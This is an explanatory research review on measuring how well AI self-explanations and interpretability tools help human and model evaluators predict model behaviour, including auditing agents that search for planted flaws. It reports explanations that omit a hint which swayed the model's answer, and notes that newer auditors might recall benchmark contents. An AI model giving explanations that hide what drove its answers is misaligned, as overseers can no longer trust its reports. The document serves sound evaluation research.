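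They also calculated the highest possible gain, given that models sometimes answer the same question differently. An observer who always predicted the most likely answer would achieve a gain of 77.8% for one Qwen model and 91.0% for one Gemma model. The explanations achieved 35.6% and 34.9%, a little less than half of the maximum for Qwen and somewhat more than a third for Gemma.

### When the model becomes easier to predict

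A tool's measured gain can fall because the model has changed. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained language models to make their descriptions of their own behaviour consistent with that behaviour. The model first generates a rule, such as which requests about privacy it will refuse. Training then changes the rule, the behaviour, or both so that they match.

In a test of the rules, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote 400 borderline requests and predicted whether the trained model, a version of Llama 3.1, would refuse them. Gemini made each prediction with and without the rule. In the table below, the scores with the rule are derived from the other two columns.

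| Training | Score without the rule | Score with the rule | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 70.6% | −0.09 |
| Rule adjusted to behaviour | 73.2% | 94.9% | 0.81 |
| Behaviour adjusted to rule | 78.5% | 72.3% | −0.29 |

Predictions with the rule improved slightly after the behaviour was adjusted, from 70.6% to 72.3%. The normalized gain in the last column fell, making the rules look less useful, because predictions without the rule improved by more. If the score without the rule had stayed at 73.0%, the normalized gain would have risen from −0.09 to −0.03.

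Pres and colleagues explain that the original rules were vague. Training a model to follow a vague rule makes it behave like a generic, well-aligned assistant, and Gemini could already predict how such an assistant behaves. The training also cut the success rate of attempts to elicit harmful answers from 15% to 0.5%. A developer who looked only at normalized gain would have thought the model had gotten worse, even though it had become safer and easier to predict.

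Adjusting the rules instead added almost 22 points, and the score without the rule barely changed. Part of this large gain might come from Gemini learning that the model seldom refuses, because the untrained model complied more readily than you would expect from its rules. Giving Gemini only the model's refusal rate would show how large that part is.

In another test, Gemini used each rule to write new requests that the model should refuse or accept. After the rules were adjusted, the model refused 92% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 36%, and accepted 99% of the others. The new rules therefore seem to describe which requests the model refuses, but they also seem to name more extreme cases. For example, one new rule prohibits instructions for creating a deadly pandemic. From it, Gemini wrote a request for the steps to engineer a highly lethal virus, which anyone could have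 predicted the model would refuse. A useful baseline would be to have Gemini write requests without seeing a rule.

Changing behaviour can also raise the gain. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) added a hint to questions, such as the user's preferred option, and selected those on which the hint changed the model's answer. The model's explanation often didn't mention the hint. On these questions, the explanations had normalized gains of −0.083 and −0.190 for two models, although the first could be due to chance.

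Luo and colleagues then removed from each question whatever the explanation had not mentioned, usually including the hint, and asked again. The gains rose to 0.211 and 0.125, with confidence intervals that extended down to zero. The models now behaved more consistently with their explanations because the unmentioned influence was gone. The researchers had chosen questions with misleading explanations, so the negative gains are weak evidence about the models' explanations in general.

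### The same test with people

Hong and Roth gave the same test to 28 people and two language models, GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4.1. The evaluators saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a follow-up. For example, one question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and GPT-4 said no. The follow-up was whether they could if someone modified them to the size, shape and weight of bowling pins.

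Explanations raised people's accuracy by 2 points. They raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by about 17 points and GPT-3.5's by about 30, averaged over the published results for GPT-4's explanations. But people had to answer every question, while the language models could decline to answer, which Hong and Roth counted as an error.

| | People | GPT-4.1 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 100% → 100% | 65% → 82% | 53% → 84% |
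| Right, out of all questions | 61% → 63% | 55% → 72% | 44% → 74% |
| Right, out of questions answered | 61% → 63% | 84% → 87% | 84% → 86% |
| Gain if coin tosses replaced declined answers | 2 points | 9 points | 15 points |

The arrows point from the score without explanations to the score with them. The averages are approximate because some rows in the published tables are inconsistent, including one with more correct answers than attempts.

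With explanations, the language models attempted far more questions but were only slightly more accurate on those they attempted. If they had tossed a coin instead of declining, about half of the gain would have disappeared. If they had been required to answer, they would probably have done better than a coin, so even more of the gain might have disappeared. A model willing to guess would therefore make the same explanations look much less useful. Forcing an answer, as Hong and Roth did with people, avoids this problem.

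The explanations may still have helped the language models more than they helped people. But the models are not good substitutes for individual participants. GPT-3.5 gave the same answer as the human participant 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them. GPT-4.1 averaged about 57% in both cases. Two evaluators whose errors were unrelated would agree about as often. For instance, if people are right 63% of the time and GPT-4.1 81%, they would agree on 0.63 × 0.81 + 0.37 × 0.19 = 58% of the questions.

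It is also unclear whether language models can at least show which questions are best for testing explanations. People gained most, 6 points, on follow-ups that added background facts, while GPT-4.1 gained least on these because it already predicted most of the answers. But with only 100 human answers per question type and condition, a 6-point difference could easily be due to chance. Researchers would need a human study large enough to rank tools reliably to find out whether a language model ranks them as people do.

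### Measuring a language model's response bias

Language models can be extremely biased towards one answer. In a pilot for *Represented but misread*, four commercial models judged whether people or AI systems had written short German chat messages. None of them identified more than 16% of the AI-written messages, even though two of the models had written them. Yet Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings showed that it could tell the messages apart fairly well, which its yes-or-no answers did not show. The area under the ROC curve for these ratings was between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the instructions.

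The main experiment in *Represented but misread* used models whose developers publish the weights, and measured their leanings in a way that also suits tests of explanations. It reads the probability of each possible answer instead of only recording which one the model gives. For a loan decision, the evaluator's preference would be

log P(sound) − log P(unsound).

A positive value means "sound" is the more likely answer. These graded preferences work like confidence ratings, so the researcher can draw a full ROC curve and calculate d-prime from its area. Counting positive values as "yes" gives the hit and false-alarm rates needed to calculate c. The calculation is meaningful only if the model would give one of the two answers. *Represented but misread* excludes any condition from its main comparisons if a model gave the two answers a combined probability below 30%.

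Each question appears twice, once with each order of the options. Suppose the preference for "sound" is 1.2 when that option comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The average, 0.8, is the evaluator's judgement without the effect of order, and half the difference, 0.4, is the effect of coming first. In the experiment, the models' answers often depended on the order. A researcher who used only one order could mistake the effect of order for an opinion about the item.

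The second variation is a sentence that states how common each kind of case is. The experiment told the models that AI systems had written 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts. By Bayes' rule, raising the stated share from 20% to 80% should change an ideal observer's preference on every text by

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = 2.77.

Models with only their initial training on large amounts of text shifted by less than this. Most of those trained further as assistants shifted by more, overreacting to the stated share, but on average it hardly changed how well they told the texts apart.

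An explanation can have the same effect as such a sentence, for instance if its tone suggests that most decisions are sound. A researcher can check by running the group without explanations at several stated shares. In this invented example, an evaluator judges loan decisions:

| Explanation | Stated share of sound decisions | Yes to sound decisions | Yes to unsound decisions | *d'* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
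| None | 20% | 46% | 14% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| None | 50% | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| None | 80% | 86% | 54% | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Shown | 50% | 86% | 54% | 1.0 | −0.6 |

The explanation had the same effect as changing the stated share to 80%, so it only made the evaluator more inclined to say yes. If the evaluator had said yes to 86% of the sound decisions and still only 31% of the unsound ones, d' would have risen to about 1.6, an increase that changing the stated share could not produce.

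The check fails if the evaluator gives nearly every item the same answer, because c is then close to its limit and can hardly change. The wording may also matter, so the experiment repeated the variation for three models with the share of human texts named first.

Hong and Roth found another bias, which this check would miss. Their evaluators tended to predict that GPT-4 would repeat its first answer. Explanations usually weakened this tendency, especially when the first answer was wrong. In a test like theirs, it makes sense to treat "same answer as before" as the yes response when calculating d' and c. This shows whether an explanation helps evaluators recognise when the model will change its answer, or just makes them expect changes more often.

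An evaluator can also fail to use information it has. In *Represented but misread*, simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity separated human-written from AI-written texts well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts in the wrong order. Response bias can't explain the reversed rankings, because it shifts all answers in the same direction. So if a language model scores poorly with a tool, the tool may still have supplied the right information. A researcher could try a different evaluator before giving up on the tool.

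### Language models as auditors

In an audit, prior knowledge includes knowing which flaws researchers often plant. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent ten guesses, and their benchmark contains 14 behaviours. If the 56 models divide evenly among these behaviours, an agent that knew the list could name any ten and succeed in 71% of runs without asking a question. That is about twice the 35.5% that the real agent achieved by chatting.

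The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, predates the benchmark, so it can't have learned the list from it. Later models may have trained on text about the benchmark. A higher success rate from a newer agent could reflect better auditing or better recall of published research.

Several easy comparisons would help. In the first, the agent submits its ten guesses without contacting the suspect model. In the next, it can chat with the model, as in the existing baseline. A placebo condition would give the agent the tool's output for a different model, without telling it so. The difference in the agent's success with real and mismatched output would measure what the tool reveals about this particular model, as long as the mismatched output doesn't point the agent towards the other model's flaw. Allowing one guess instead of ten would also make lucky guesses rarer.

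The framework of Guo and colleagues also applies to tools that summarise a model's internal activity, so it can show whether an auditor that doesn't improve with a tool lacks useful information or fails to use it. Suppose an auditor must identify which of two equally likely models is running. It is right 60% of the time when given only the models' answers, and 62% when also given a list of active internal features. If an ideal observer could reach 90% with the same features, the auditor is failing to use most of the information, and improving the auditor should come before improving the tool. If the ideal observer could reach only 63%, the features add little useful information.

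Tools that describe a model's internal activity in words should also be compared with an evaluator that sees only the model's input. On Li and colleagues' questions, such an evaluator matched or beat the tools. A more informative test would use questions whose answers the input doesn't reveal and nobody could know in advance.

Pres and colleagues built a test of this kind for models' descriptions of themselves. They invented 100 coins, each with its own probability of landing heads, and trained a model to produce sequences of flips for each named coin. They also taught it to state the probability for half of the coins, then asked it for the probabilities of the other half. General knowledge doesn't help the model answer, because a coin's name doesn't reveal its bias.

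The researchers scored the answers with R², which is 1 if the stated probabilities match the actual ones perfectly. Stating the average for every coin would score 0, which serves as a prior-only baseline. On 40 of the coins whose probability the model had encountered only through flips, it scored −0.40, worse than that baseline. Training it to make its statements agree with its own flips raised this to 0.60. It scored 0.63 on ten other coins left out of that training. A model that had learned the stated probabilities of the other 90 coins directly scored 0.69 on the same ten.
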